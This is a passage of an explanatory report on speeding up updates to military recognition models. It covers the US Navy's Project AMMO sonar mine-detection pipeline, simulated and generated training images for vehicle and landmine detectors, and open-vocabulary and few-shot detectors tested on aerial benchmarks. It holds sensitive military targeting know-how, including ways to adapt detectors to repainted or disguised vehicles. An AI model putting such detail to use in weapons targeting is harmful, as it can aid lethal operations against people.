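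The Ukrainian footage covers less than the "every weather condition, every terrain type" that Kant described to DefenseScoop. It comes from one country, so it can't include every terrain, and Maven's models did much worse when they moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines. It probably also includes little of the worst weather, since small drones often can't fly in it.

Armies at peace have no comparable supply of combat footage. Euromaidan Press reports that Western countries train on satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets, while Ukraine keeps adding new pictures of Russian equipment as that equipment changes. Buying access to Ukraine's data narrows the gap much more for an army that expects to fight Russia on similar ground than for one that expects to fight at sea or against another country's vehicles. Ukraine's advantage also depends on the war continuing. After a ceasefire,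 its drones would film far fewer Russian vehicles, and its data would slowly become outdated as Russian equipment changed.

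## The US Navy's Project AMMO: retraining cut from months to days

The US Navy says that Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) cut the time to update the recognition models on its underwater drones, which search the seabed for mines, from six months to a few days. Ukraine's defence ministry has not published how long its models take to update. The Navy ran the project with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces. No other military retraining pipeline is as well documented in public, though nearly all the documentation comes from the Navy, DIU and the companies they paid.

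### Sand, rocks and fish traps

A mine-hunting drone may carry side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to either side and records the echoes. An object on the seabed appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. On flat sand, a compact bright patch with a shadow of the right length is a good sign of a mine, but on a rocky seabed many boulders look the same.

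A reef holds far more objects that look like mines than flat sand does, so false alarms would rise even if the model classified each rock as accurately as before. It will probably be less accurate, because its training images contained few such rocks. Raising the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms is risky, since a missed mine can sink a ship. Objects also change while they lie on the seabed. Marine Technology News' *Researchers Improving Collaboration Between Divers and AUVs* gives the example of a tyre so overgrown with mussels that it no longer looks like one. The article also reports that large collections of labelled sonar images have always been scarce.

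AMMO began with a fault of this sort. *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025) describes a group of mine-hunting drones that gave false alarms after the Navy moved them to a different location. Beck, who ran DIU, and Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's AI office, attributed the false alarms to distribution shift. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for research proposals, states that existing models suit uniform seabeds with little marine life. When a bidder asked about future sensors, the Navy replied that it did not expect algorithms to work on data they had not been trained on.

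### Hard drives by air

A commercial developer with this problem would add new images, retrain the model, test it and send out the update. The Navy needed six months, for reasons that had little to do with machine learning. According to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software supplier, the Navy updated recognition software only when it serviced the vehicles. In Taylor's *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (2024), Beck says operators of the Lionfish drone removed the software, mailed it to engineers and got it back six months later. Beck and Plumb also blame the Pentagon's separate secure networks, which forced people to fly hard drives from place to place.

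AMMO separated software updates from hardware work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy could now send a new model to a drone when it surfaced, without lifting it out of the water. The drone still has to surface because ordinary radio signals hardly penetrate seawater.

### From the recording to the new model

According to Fiddler AI, one of the companies chosen, DIU advertised in May 2022 for "machine learning operations" software, which manages models after their first training. DIU chose five companies from 30 proposals and signed prototype agreements with them that autumn. Bloomberg reported that their contracts were worth up to $7.5 million.

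The pipeline starts when sailors receive a drone's sonar and camera images, review what the model has marked, and separate fish traps from explosives. Fiddler's software compares the new images with the training images, using the list of numbers into which a model converts each image. Similar images get similar lists, so the software alerts the developers if the lists from the latest mission have drifted from those in the training set. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes how the software then plots the images as dots on a flat map, where unfamiliar ones form clusters, and helps explain mistakes such as taking a plane for a ship on sonar.

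Some of these alerts will be harmless, but a missing alert is more dangerous. If a model mistakes a new mine for a boulder, the mine's dot may land among the boulders and set off no alert. No one will then discover the error unless a sailor or diver identifies the object.

Like Fiddler's tools, Arize AI's monitor models and data. They also group similar images so that developers can find new targets faster, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry *Arize Ai*. A developer who has noticed one odd cylinder can look through the images grouped with it instead of searching a mission's recordings from the start.

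The developers then retrain the model on Domino's platform, which connects the other companies' tools and gives each team access to the data it is allowed to see. Weights & Biases has published little about its part in AMMO, but its commercial product records the settings, data and scores of each training run so that developers can compare versions and repeat a run that worked.

Latent AI's software fits the finished model to the drone. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* describes how the software stores the model's internal values less precisely and translates the model into instructions for a particular chip. Storing each value in 8 bits instead of 32 would shrink a 100-megabyte model to 25 megabytes. At an assumed one megabit a second, the smaller model would take about 3 minutes to send instead of 13, so the drone could dive again sooner. Latent AI claims that its optimised models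 run four times as fast and save 20 per cent of the power. DIU calls the loss of accuracy minimal but gives no figure.

The published job descriptions for the five companies don't mention labelling. The sailors' decisions are an obvious source of labels, and in its 2023 call for proposals the Navy asked for algorithms that could learn from those decisions without getting worse at their existing tasks. It is unclear whether AMMO uses the decisions this way. Beck and Plumb wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon was still buying labelled data and looking for ways to need less of it.

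### What fell by 97 per cent

The Navy tried the whole pipeline in autumn 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. ExecutiveBiz quotes Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, as saying that participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent the models back to the operators. DIU and the Navy reported that this cut the time needed to update a model by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days.

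Taking 97 per cent off six months leaves about five and a half days. That is close to the six days Beck gave for an exercise with the Australians, which may well have been the same one. But the suppliers have published several other figures. An earlier Domino announcement, which Defense and Munitions carried, gave two weeks, while Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* now gives six days.

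| Who gave the figure | What it measures | Before | After | Cut (calculated unless quoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and DIU | Updating the models on the drones, in an exercise | 6 months | A few days | 97% (quoted) |
| Beck, in Taylor | Changing a drone's software and returning it | 6 months | 1–2 weeks; 6 days in an exercise | 92–96%; 97% |
| Domino, in Defense and Munitions | Putting a model on the drones | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
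| Domino, in Defense and Munitions | Retraining the models | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Domino Data Lab, current | Putting a model on the drones | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
| Domino Data Lab, current | Retraining for a wider range of threats | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Latent AI | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days | 97% and "18x" (both quoted) |

Much of the disagreement disappears if one to two weeks was the normal result by early 2024 and six days was the best, achieved in an exercise. Latent AI's two figures still don't match, because an eighteenfold reduction is a 94 per cent cut and would leave ten days.

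Domino's 12-month figure is harder to interpret. Retraining for new threats should take longer than delivering a finished model, since somebody first has to obtain examples of the new mines. But if one job followed the other, the old process took 18 months and the new one takes 12 days, and nobody at DIU or the Navy has claimed that. Both of Domino's announcements give the same new time for retraining as for delivery, which suggests that it covers the whole process from new data to updated drone and that Domino has counted it twice. The safest estimate of the update lag is therefore one to two weeks in ordinary use and about six days at best. It is unclear whether either figure includes formal approval of the new version.

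No independent body appears to have checked these figures. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* and Verdict (2024) relay what DIU and the Navy announced, and Bloomberg's numbers come from DIU officials. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that DIU had only a limited ability to gauge its own progress, though it reviewed the whole organisation rather than AMMO. The reduction itself is believable, because most of a six-month postal delay is easy to eliminate. There is much less reason to be confident in the models, since delivering one in six days doesn't show that it performs well, and neither the Navy nor its suppliers have published recall or false-alarm rates from before and after an update.

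Bloomberg also reported that the AI tools let the Navy shorten missions by two days and use 10 fewer sailors on them. Those savings come from using a model to search the images, and would exist even if updates still took six months.

### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The contracts have grown quickly. In April 2025 Domino, which leads the work of the other four companies, received $16.5 million from a Pentagon fund for getting new technology into service. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that the award also widened the project beyond mines. A year later the Navy gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 May, dates the contract to the previous week and links it to the Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

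Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to look for Iranian ones in the strait, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year". His example was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The one-week estimate also assumes that the Navy has sonar images of Iranian mines. If it has none, someone must first find mines or make copies, and record them on a similar seabed.

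In late August, US Central Command declared the transit routes through the strait free of mines. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, says the clearance took four and a half months, so it must have started around mid-April, shortly before the new contract. That was too short for a six-month update but long enough for more than 20 six-day updates.

Whether the Navy made any such updates is not public. Stephen N R (2026), in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, describes an operation that used both divers and drones, so little can be inferred about the recognition models from how long it took. Domino's blog post of 24 August repeats the six-day figure and does not mention the strait. Even the Navy may not know how well its models did there, because calculating recall requires the number of mines they missed, and Iran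 claims that only it knows where the mines are.

### The developers who stayed

According to ExecutiveBiz, DIU said the new tools let the Navy's model developers concentrate on building and refining recognition models. DIU named the developers as Northrop Grumman, the sonar software company SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Domino also refers to three contracted teams. These teams still decide which images to add, whether a cluster of odd echoes is a new kind of mine or rock, and what to change when a retrained model performs poorly. Agents might take over some of this work, but AMMO's published results do not depend on them.

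The timings also suggest that the project mainly removed waiting. If people can now collect data, retrain a model and return it in six days, the work that still needs them fits into six days. The other 176 or so days went on mailing drives, waiting for a vehicle's next service, and chores that software now does. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that training itself used to take months and is now thirty times as fast.

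A shorter delay can even mean more work for engineers if models are updated more often. If each update took 10 person-days of a developer's time, two updates a year would take 20 person-days. If the Navy used the pipeline to the full, with an update every six days, it would need about 610 person-days a year, or nearly three people working full time. The pipeline itself also needs engineers. When NIWC Pacific, a Navy technology centre, announced plans in November 2024 to buy the AMMO tools, it included engineering services to install, connect and configure them. It planned to buy from Domino without competition, under a legal exception for cases where only one supplier can meet the need.

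If Domino's staff had refused to continue, the Navy would by its own account have had no other supplier for that work, at least in 2024. The shared platform may, however, make the model developers easier to replace. Another team can pick up the work more easily when the images and training records are stored there instead of on the first team's hard drives, provided the Navy gives it access. It would also help a replacement team if suppliers handed over taxpayer-funded data without a struggle and delivered test data along with their models, as Beck and Plumb wrote that they expect.

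Lockheed Martin reports even faster retraining for a system that detects submarines. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes SensorMAX, which the Navy tried in July 2026 during an exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped floating microphones, and when a new sound turned up, system operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the aircraft. They could do this without sending anything to the engineers who had built the model. Lockheed says each retraining takes less than five minutes, but that excludes the time needed to notice the sound and identify its source, and the company reported no error rates.

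## Simulated images as training data for new targets

Lockheed's submarine detector can learn a new sound in minutes, but only after a microphone has recorded it. Ukraine's video models and the US Navy's sonar models also can't be retrained on a changed object until somebody has collected examples of it. Simulated images could shorten that part of the update lag, because a computer can produce thousands of pictures of a truck that drones have rarely or never filmed.

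### Pictures that come with their labels

A developer starts with a 3D model of the vehicle's shape, with an image of its paint wrapped around it. A rendering program places the model in a scene, adds light and a virtual camera, and calculates the picture. Because the program placed the vehicle, it can also label the vehicle's bounding box and class without anyone drawing by hand. TNO's *The effect of simulation variety* (Eker, Heslinga and colleagues, 2023) put 3D models of military vehicles in front of many backgrounds and varied the distance, rotation and surface. In such a system, a developer can represent a new coat of paint by adding another surface.

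Automatic labels can still be wrong. One dataset made with a video game contains bounding boxes around objects that trees hide completely, probably because the software that checked visibility ignored leaves.

Developers disagree about what makes a simulated image useful for training. Some try to make it look like a photograph. Others use domain randomization, which varies colours, lighting, backgrounds and poses so widely, even unrealistically, that the real world should fall within the range. In *The Impact of Domain Randomization on Object Detection* (2019), this approach scored 25 per cent better than ordinary fine-tuning when only about 200 labelled images were available. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, a survey from the same year, cites studies on both sides. More recent evidence leans towards variety. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga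 and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish defence research agency, cites several studies in which more variation helped more than greater realism.

Image generators, which produce pictures from a written description, don't need a 3D model. They can also edit real photographs, for example by changing a vehicle's appearance or the weather while keeping the rest of the scene. But they are harder to control. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO prompted a generator for a Boxer armoured vehicle seen at an angle and half hidden behind boulders. The images left out much of this and tended to show vehicles from the front. The team then fixed the viewpoint by giving the generator an outline drawing, but they needed a 3D model to make the drawing.

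### Renders, photographs and mixtures

Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, trained detectors on simulated images only and tested them on real ones. Mean average precision reached 94.8 out of 100 for four types of vehicle, but only 26.1 for street scenes filmed by drones over Chinese cities, where detectors trained on real images had scored 62 to 65.

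TNO's 2026 experiment was harder than the four-vehicle test because it used 15 vehicle types, several of them very similar. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector on 150 renders of each type, on 8 or 24 photographs of each, or on both, and tested it on 449 other photographs. The detector scored 26.6 with renders alone, 62.9 with eight photographs of each type, and 77.8 with those photographs and the renders combined. It already drew accurate boxes, and the extra images mainly helped it to tell similar vehicles apart. Renders alone may therefore be enough to find a truck but not to determine which side it belongs to.

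Used alone, the generator's images scored 48.8, better than the renders, but they helped less when added to the photographs, bringing the score to 70.9. This is probably because the generator had been trained on the same eight photographs, while the renders showed the vehicles from new angles. The best mixture of eight photographs, renders and outline-guided generated images scored 82.7, almost the same as 24 photographs alone (83.1). In that comparison, adding 300 artificial images of each type raised the score about as much as adding 16 photographs. Labelling 16 photographs takes about a quarter of an hour, so artificial images save little labour here, but they are valuable when nobody can get the extra photographs.

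The TNO team also used ten more labelled photographs of each type to choose the best version of each detector during training, so the detector trained on eight photographs of each type needed 18. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the web, in which targets are easier to detect than a truck that covers a few dozen pixels in drone video.

The German Aerospace Center trained a drone detector on far more images, about 131,000 rendered and 5,200 real, so about 4 per cent were real (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2025, *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*). On footage with many trees in the background, it missed 14 per cent of drones, compared with 34 per cent for the same detector trained on about 10,000 simpler renders. On footage with mostly buildings, the share of missed drones fell from 45 to 21 per cent, but the share of detections that were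 false alarms rose from 7 to 17 per cent. The developers had designed the simpler renders to resemble these two sets of footage, yet the detector trained on the larger and more varied collection still missed fewer drones. This suggests that variety helps, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the new renders from that of the real images.

*Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* (Malizia, Enting and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to train a landmine detector without labelled photographs. The detector was meant to find mines in grass for humanitarian clearance. A commercial AI model used one photograph of the site to write a program that built a rough 3D copy of the ground and plants. The researchers added 3D models of two kinds of mine, rendered 1,000 images, and used an image generator to make them more realistic. On 4,436 real frames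 from an American site, the detector trained on these images scored 58 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A detector trained on 22,756 labelled real frames from Italy scored 39. The comparison somewhat favours the artificial images, because the researchers had up to ten photographs of the American site when making them, while the other detector was trained without any. Even the better detector missed more than 40 per cent of the mines.

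| Experiment | Simulated or generated images only | Real images only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues, four vehicle types | 94.8 | – | – |
| Ruis and colleagues, city streets from drones | 26.1 | 62–65 | – |
| Ruis and colleagues, airliners from satellites (stricter measure) | 40.8 | 75 | – |
| Fokkinga and colleagues, 15 vehicle types, 8 photographs of each | 26.6 | 62.9 | 77.8 |
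| Fokkinga and colleagues, 15 vehicle types, 24 photographs of each | 26.6 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Lenhard and colleagues, drones in front of trees | 42.3 (simpler renders) | – | 77.4 |
| Malizia and colleagues, landmines (F1) | 58.4 | 39.3 (another site) | – |

A dash means the comparison has no such score. The tests differ too much to compare one row with another. In Fokkinga's tests, renders added 14.9 points with eight photographs but only 4.8 with 24.

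Training only on rendered images can occasionally work better than training on real ones. *An Annotation Saved is an Annotation Earned* (2019) reports this result for a detector of particular objects. For military vehicles, though, the TNO results make photographs the safer choice wherever an army has them.

### Why a few photographs help so much

The simulated-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a detector trained on simulated images is used on real ones. Renders usually have less fine texture than photographs. A pasted vehicle may also be slightly sharper than its background, and a detector can learn to detect that sharpness instead of the vehicle. This shortcut works on other renders but fails on real photographs.

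A few real images can correct such shortcuts. In another TNO experiment, *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024), adding two photographs of each vehicle type raised the score from 33.8 to 55.9. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on simulated images mainly in their last layers, which combine simple features such as edges into objects. If so, a few photographs may be enough to change how the detector combines features it already has. According to the review, the reason for the effect is still an open question.

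The ratio of real to simulated images also matters. Fokkinga and colleagues repeated the photographs until they made up about half the training set, so with eight photographs and 150 renders, each photograph appeared about 19 times as often as each render. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Data Augmentation and Adaptation* (2019) tested up to three generated images for every real one. The generated images helped when the training set had few real vehicles but made the detector worse with the two largest sets. No ratio works for every task, so an engineer, or a program that can run many trials, has to find a good one for each.

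### Ten photographs of a new paint scheme

Suppose an army has a 3D model of a supply truck and finds ten roadside photographs of the truck in new paint. The photographs are poor training images for a drone, which sees trucks from above, but an artist can use them to paint the new pattern onto the model. The artist makes 20 versions, with different widths, fading and mud. A program places each version in 30 scenes and renders it from 10 camera positions, which gives 6,000 labelled images. At an assumed 10 seconds per image, one computer would render them all in about 17 hours. Labelling 6,000 real frames by hand, at a minute each, would take 100 hours.

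The 6,000 images are much less varied than their number suggests, because they show only 20 versions of the paint and 30 scenes. Fewer images might be enough. In the landmine study, going from 100 images to 1,000 raised the score only from 51 to 58. A bigger risk is that roadside photographs don't show the roof, so the artist has to guess what is painted on the part a drone sees first.

An engineer mixes the renders with the old training images and the ten photographs, retrains the detector and checks it on real footage. All this might take five days, when waiting for enough drone footage would take three weeks. The earlier example of an opponent who repaints every 28 days shows what the time is worth. There, recall was 0.8 on familiar paint and 0.3 on new paint, and an update on day 21 gave an average of 0.425. If renders lift recall to only 0.6 on day 5, and real footage restores the full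 0.8 on day 21, the average becomes:

(5 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8)/28 = 0.60

A mediocre update that arrives early can therefore be worth having, provided it doesn't cause many more false alarms.

### What people still do

Programs already do much of the routine work. In the TNO experiment with image generators, one AI model described the photographs, another wrote new scene descriptions, and a general-purpose detector drew the bounding boxes. The researchers checked samples by eye. In the Belgian study, an AI model built the scene.

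Somebody still has to make or obtain the 3D model. *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) notes that the quality of available models varies a lot between vehicle types. Earlier TNO detectors had identified some types up to 85 per cent of the time and others never. Software can reconstruct an object from a video that shows it from all sides, but an army usually gets such a video only after capturing the vehicle. It is therefore much easier to simulate a familiar truck with new paint than a new truck.

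People also judge whether the important parts of the images are realistic. When Malizia and colleagues let the generator alter their pictures freely, it turned some mines into plants that were still labelled "mine". When they stopped it from changing the mines at all, the mines looked artificial and the detector missed about 80 per cent of one kind. Letting the generator change the mines slightly worked best, and recall for that kind roughly doubled to 42 per cent. The researchers could find this setting only by testing detectors on labelled real images.

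Such judgements need engineers, though perhaps less of their time. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) advises armies to use artificial training images only with great caution and under the supervision of machine-learning experts. It bases this advice on tests in which models trained on an older generator's images performed worse than those trained on real photographs. The camera maker Teledyne FLIR, which sells models built with simulated data, is more optimistic. In *Using Synthetic Data to Accelerate AI Perception Model Development for Object Detection*, the company says its system can add new target classes without restarting "months-long data collection and labeling campaigns", but concedes that real data remains important for precise classification.

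### Preparing for paint that nobody has used yet

If a simulator could produce every disguise in advance, there would be no update lag, because the model would already recognise new paint on the day it appeared. This is partly realistic, since training with random patches gave the ARMOR detector some protection against patterns that were not in its training data.

But a simulator covers only the variations that a person or program has specified. Randomising paint does not prepare a detector for branches that hide a target's outline, tyres laid on a wing, or a mannequin beside a mock gun. A program could add these, but only after something had prompted it to. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider variation in training does not guarantee good performance in the field, because it is hard to anticipate which variations will occur.

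A test set from the same simulator will not reveal the omission, because it lacks whatever the training images lack. Malizia and colleagues found that nearly all their detectors scored 99 or more out of 100 on generated images held out from training. On real images, the same detectors' F1 scores ranged from 5 to 62.

Training a detector on simulated disguises before they appear can still delay its failure. Suppose crews could plausibly use 100 disguises and simulated images have prepared the detector for 90 of them. An opponent who tries them in random order, for 28 days each, would need about nine attempts on average to find one that fools the detector, so it would keep working for more than seven months. An opponent who has captured a drone could test all 100 on his own trucks first and start with one of the ten that fool it.

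## Detectors that need only a text description or a few examples

Simulated images can replace missing footage, but an engineer still has to retrain the detector on them. An open-vocabulary detector may need no retraining, because the user describes the object in ordinary words, such as "truck with black and white stripes". Other methods adapt a large, general detector to a new object with about ten labelled examples instead of thousands. If either approach worked well on military footage, an operator could adapt the detector to a newly painted vehicle within minutes by changing a phrase or labelling a few pictures.

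### Matching image regions to words

An ordinary detector can report only the classes it was trained on. An open-vocabulary detector combines two networks. One turns each region of an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Developers train both on captioned pictures, adjusting the networks until each picture's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from those of unrelated captions. CLIP, which pioneered this approach, learned from 400 million captioned images, according to *TinyVLM* (2026).

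Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the phrase "truck" becomes (0.6, 0.8) and a region of the image becomes (0.8, 0.6). The program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

similarity = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The highest possible similarity is 1. If the program keeps every box that scores above 0.5, it reports a truck. If the word "haystack" becomes the vector (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to the same region is 0.28, so the program doesn't report a haystack.

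The best-known recent system of this kind is Meta's SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe. It takes a short phrase, an example box or both, and outlines every matching object in an image or short video. It also estimates separately whether the object is in the picture at all:

score of a region = (probability that the region matches, if the object is in the picture) × (probability that the object is in the picture)

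The program might give a bush a score of 0.9 for looking like a truck, but if it puts the chance of any truck in the whole scene at only 0.2, the bush's combined score is 0.18 and the program drops it. That should help with drone footage, most of which shows empty ground.

Changing a phrase can be much quicker than installing a new model. Some faster detectors, such as YOLO-World, use phrases converted into numbers beforehand, so the drone needn't carry the language network. A phrase stored as 512 numbers takes up about a kilobyte, and sending it over an assumed one-megabit-per-second link takes about a hundredth of a second. A new 50-megabyte detector would take nearly seven minutes to send, after days of training and testing.

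However, a phrase can describe only what the camera shows. "Orange truck", for instance, would match road crews' trucks as well as repainted army trucks. SAM 3 also accepts no more than one or two attributes per phrase, unless a separate language model breaks a longer description into short phrases.

### A hundred unusual image collections

Open-vocabulary detectors do well on everyday photographs. SAM 3 scores 56.4 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of common objects, without training on its labels. But captioned pictures from the web include many of cars and dogs and few taken from the air or with thermal cameras, so a COCO score is weak evidence of how the same detector would do on a battlefield.

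Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Roboflow100-VL*, from 100 public image collections of subjects that are rare on the web. The collections include aerial photographs, X-rays, factory defects and plants, with 564 classes in total. The team spent 1,693 hours labelling, checking and preparing them. They tested detectors given only the class names ("zero-shot"), detectors also given about ten labelled examples of each class ("ten-shot"), and ordinary detectors trained on all the labels. Carion and colleagues ran SAM 3 on the same benchmark.

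| What the detector received | All 100 collections | Aerial collections |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only: Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| Class names only: SAM 3 | 15.2 | – |
| Class names and ten examples, without training: MQ-GLIP | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples: small YOLO detectors | 20.1–23.4 | 13.8–18.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples: Grounding DINO | 33.3 | 31.8 |
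| Fine-tuning on ten examples: SAM 3 | 36.5 | – |
| Training on a tenth of the labels: small YOLO detectors | 38.7–41.7 | 32.7–36.8 |
| Training on all the labels: small detectors | 54.9–59.4 | 49.5–55.2 |

The scores are mean average precision on the stricter overlap measure. With class names alone, the best detector reached less than a third of the score from ordinary training. Ten examples roughly doubled its score, provided the team fine-tuned it on them. Ten labels take about ten minutes to draw, whereas the full collections contain an average of about 2,400 labelled objects per class, including test objects.

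Large general detectors also learned more from the ten examples than small ones did. Grounding DINO gained more than any YOLO detector, presumably because its earlier training had covered many related objects. An army that starts from such a model may therefore need fewer pictures of a new vehicle.

Robicheaux and colleagues drew several random sets of examples and chose those in which the objects were largest. In a separate check on street scenes, doing this instead of picking at random raised the score only from 17.2 to 17.5. But the first pictures of a new Russian vehicle may be much worse than average, with the vehicle small, blurred or half under a net.

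### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The benchmark's makers also ran a competition on 20 of the collections. Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on ten examples of each class, again scored 33.3, and the best 2025 entry scored 50.1. On the aerial collections, the winner scored 51.3 and Grounding DINO scored 39.8.

The 2026 winner scored 53.9. *How ZERO Won the CVPR 2026 Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge* (Kim, 2026) describes the system, which Kim's company, Superb AI, sells. A program first searched for better class names, because many of the originals were abbreviations or technical terms. SAM 3 and the company's own detector then drew boxes around unlabelled objects in the training images, and a large language model that accepts images assigned each box to a class or rejected it. The company fine-tuned its detector on the enlarged set and searched for the best training settings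 for each collection separately.

The winner's score of 53.9 with ten examples can't be compared directly with the full-training scores of 54.9 to 59.4, because it covers only 20 collections and they cover all 100. The small gap therefore doesn't show that ten examples now do nearly as well as full training. Superb AI also tuned its system on validation images, and Kim doesn't say how many labels those had. The winning system combined three versions of the detector and ran them on enlarged, mirrored and divided copies of each picture. With three sizes and a mirror image of each, that would be 18 runs per picture even before dividing it, which is practical on a server but not on a drone.

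Methods without any training did much worse on the same 20 collections. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 16.3 for SAM 3 with class names. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that can read text and images, scored 21.9 with class names, 23.0 with written instructions added, and 23.9 with the example pictures added as well. Showing examples made some other models worse. For example, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model, fell from 11.4 to 7.0.

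Gare and colleagues got better results by using the examples to improve the description. Their program runs the model on the example images, finds its worst mistakes and has a language model revise the description. For instance, the revision drops the black jersey if that detail made the model miss a volleyball player, and adds "actively jumping" if the model marked a player who was only standing. This raised Gemini's score to 26.4 and a larger Qwen model's from 11.9 to 21.6. The same method could revise "green army truck" after the model missed a striped one, but somebody would have to label a few striped trucks first.

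This year the competition added a track that forbids fine-tuning (Roboflow, *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026*, 2026). On another benchmark, *FSOD-VFM* (Feng et al., 2026) reports a score of 31.6 with ten examples and no training, up from 21.4 for earlier methods. General models released since these tests may also do better than Gemini 3 Pro. Small differences between methods mean little, though, because *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same method on a few examples differed by 20 to 28 per cent.

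Rewording the text description currently gets about half the score of fine-tuning on ten examples, but an army could still use a new phrase for the first few days while it prepares an update.

### Aerial, thermal and military images

A detector can fail to match a phrase to an object seen from above. Dabaja and Celik (2026) explain in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* that web captions mostly describe pictures taken at ground level. The numbers for "school" therefore reflect walls and windows, while a satellite image shows a flat roof. In the two-number example, a truck seen from above might become (0.96, −0.28). Its similarity would be 0.35 to "truck" and 0.94 to "haystack", so the program would report a haystack.

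Dabaja and Celik tested SAM 3, without further training, on two large collections of satellite and aerial images. It did better than four other open-vocabulary detectors, but its results were still poor when it was given only a phrase. Accuracy rose sharply when they drew a box around one real example. The box had to be in the same image, so this method could help an operator mark the rest of a convoy only once they had found one truck.

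Some detectors accept examples from other pictures, which is what an operator would need. YOLOE, a fast detector of this type, scored 13.2 on the 20 Roboflow collections from example pictures alone, compared with 9.2 from class names. *LAB-Det* (2026) instead turns a single example picture into a written description for an existing detector.

These models don't always do poorly on overhead images. In Gare and colleagues' tests, SAM 3 scored 32.3 on the aerial collections, twice its average. Training on aerial images also helps a lot. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a detector built for aerial images, given both phrases and 32 example pictures, scored 83.6 on one of the collections that Dabaja and Celik used. That score uses the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the Roboflow scores. The images also differ from drone video. In the sharpest of them, each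 pixel covers half a metre, so a seven-metre truck is 14 pixels long.

No public test of SAM 3 on military vehicles appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from SAM 3's developers, Carion and colleagues, who warn that without fine-tuning it struggles with fine distinctions, such as between types of aircraft, especially in unusual imagery such as thermal pictures. Military targeting often requires both fine distinctions and unusual imagery. Ready-made detectors also did poorly on military footage in the European test, but TNO's results suggest that fine-tuning on a few military photographs is more promising, at least for close-ups.

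### A large model labels and a small one flies

SAM 3 has about 850 million adjustable values, which take up 1.7 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. It processes an image in 30 milliseconds on an H200, a graphics card for data centres. If a drone's chip were a hundredth as fast, each image would take 3 seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time. Following objects through video takes more computing power. Carion and colleagues used two H200s to follow up to 10 objects at 30 frames a second, and eight H200s to follow 64 objects.

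Even YOLO-World, one of the smaller open-vocabulary detectors, needs 50 to 100 megabytes, according to *TinyVLM*, and it trades some accuracy for speed. A drone could send its video to a large model on the ground, but only while its radio link isn't jammed. Model size matters less in systems such as Ukraine's Vezha, where the video already goes to a server.

The usual workaround is to have the large model label new footage on a server, then train a small detector on those labels. One H200 GPU could search a million frames for one phrase in a little over eight hours. People spending a minute on each frame would need almost 17,000 hours. This approach suits Ukraine's preference for small models, each trained for one kind of footage. It removes most of the manual labelling, but a person or program still has to train, test and install each new version.

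The quality of such labels depends on how thoroughly people or other models check them. Carion and colleagues kept all pictures of food and drink out of SAM 3's training, then compared three sets of labels for adapting it to them. SAM 3 improved only a little with its own unchecked labels. For the second set, other AI models judged whether each outline was good and whether SAM 3 had found every object. With enough of these images, SAM 3 did about as well as it did with the third set, which people had helped to make.

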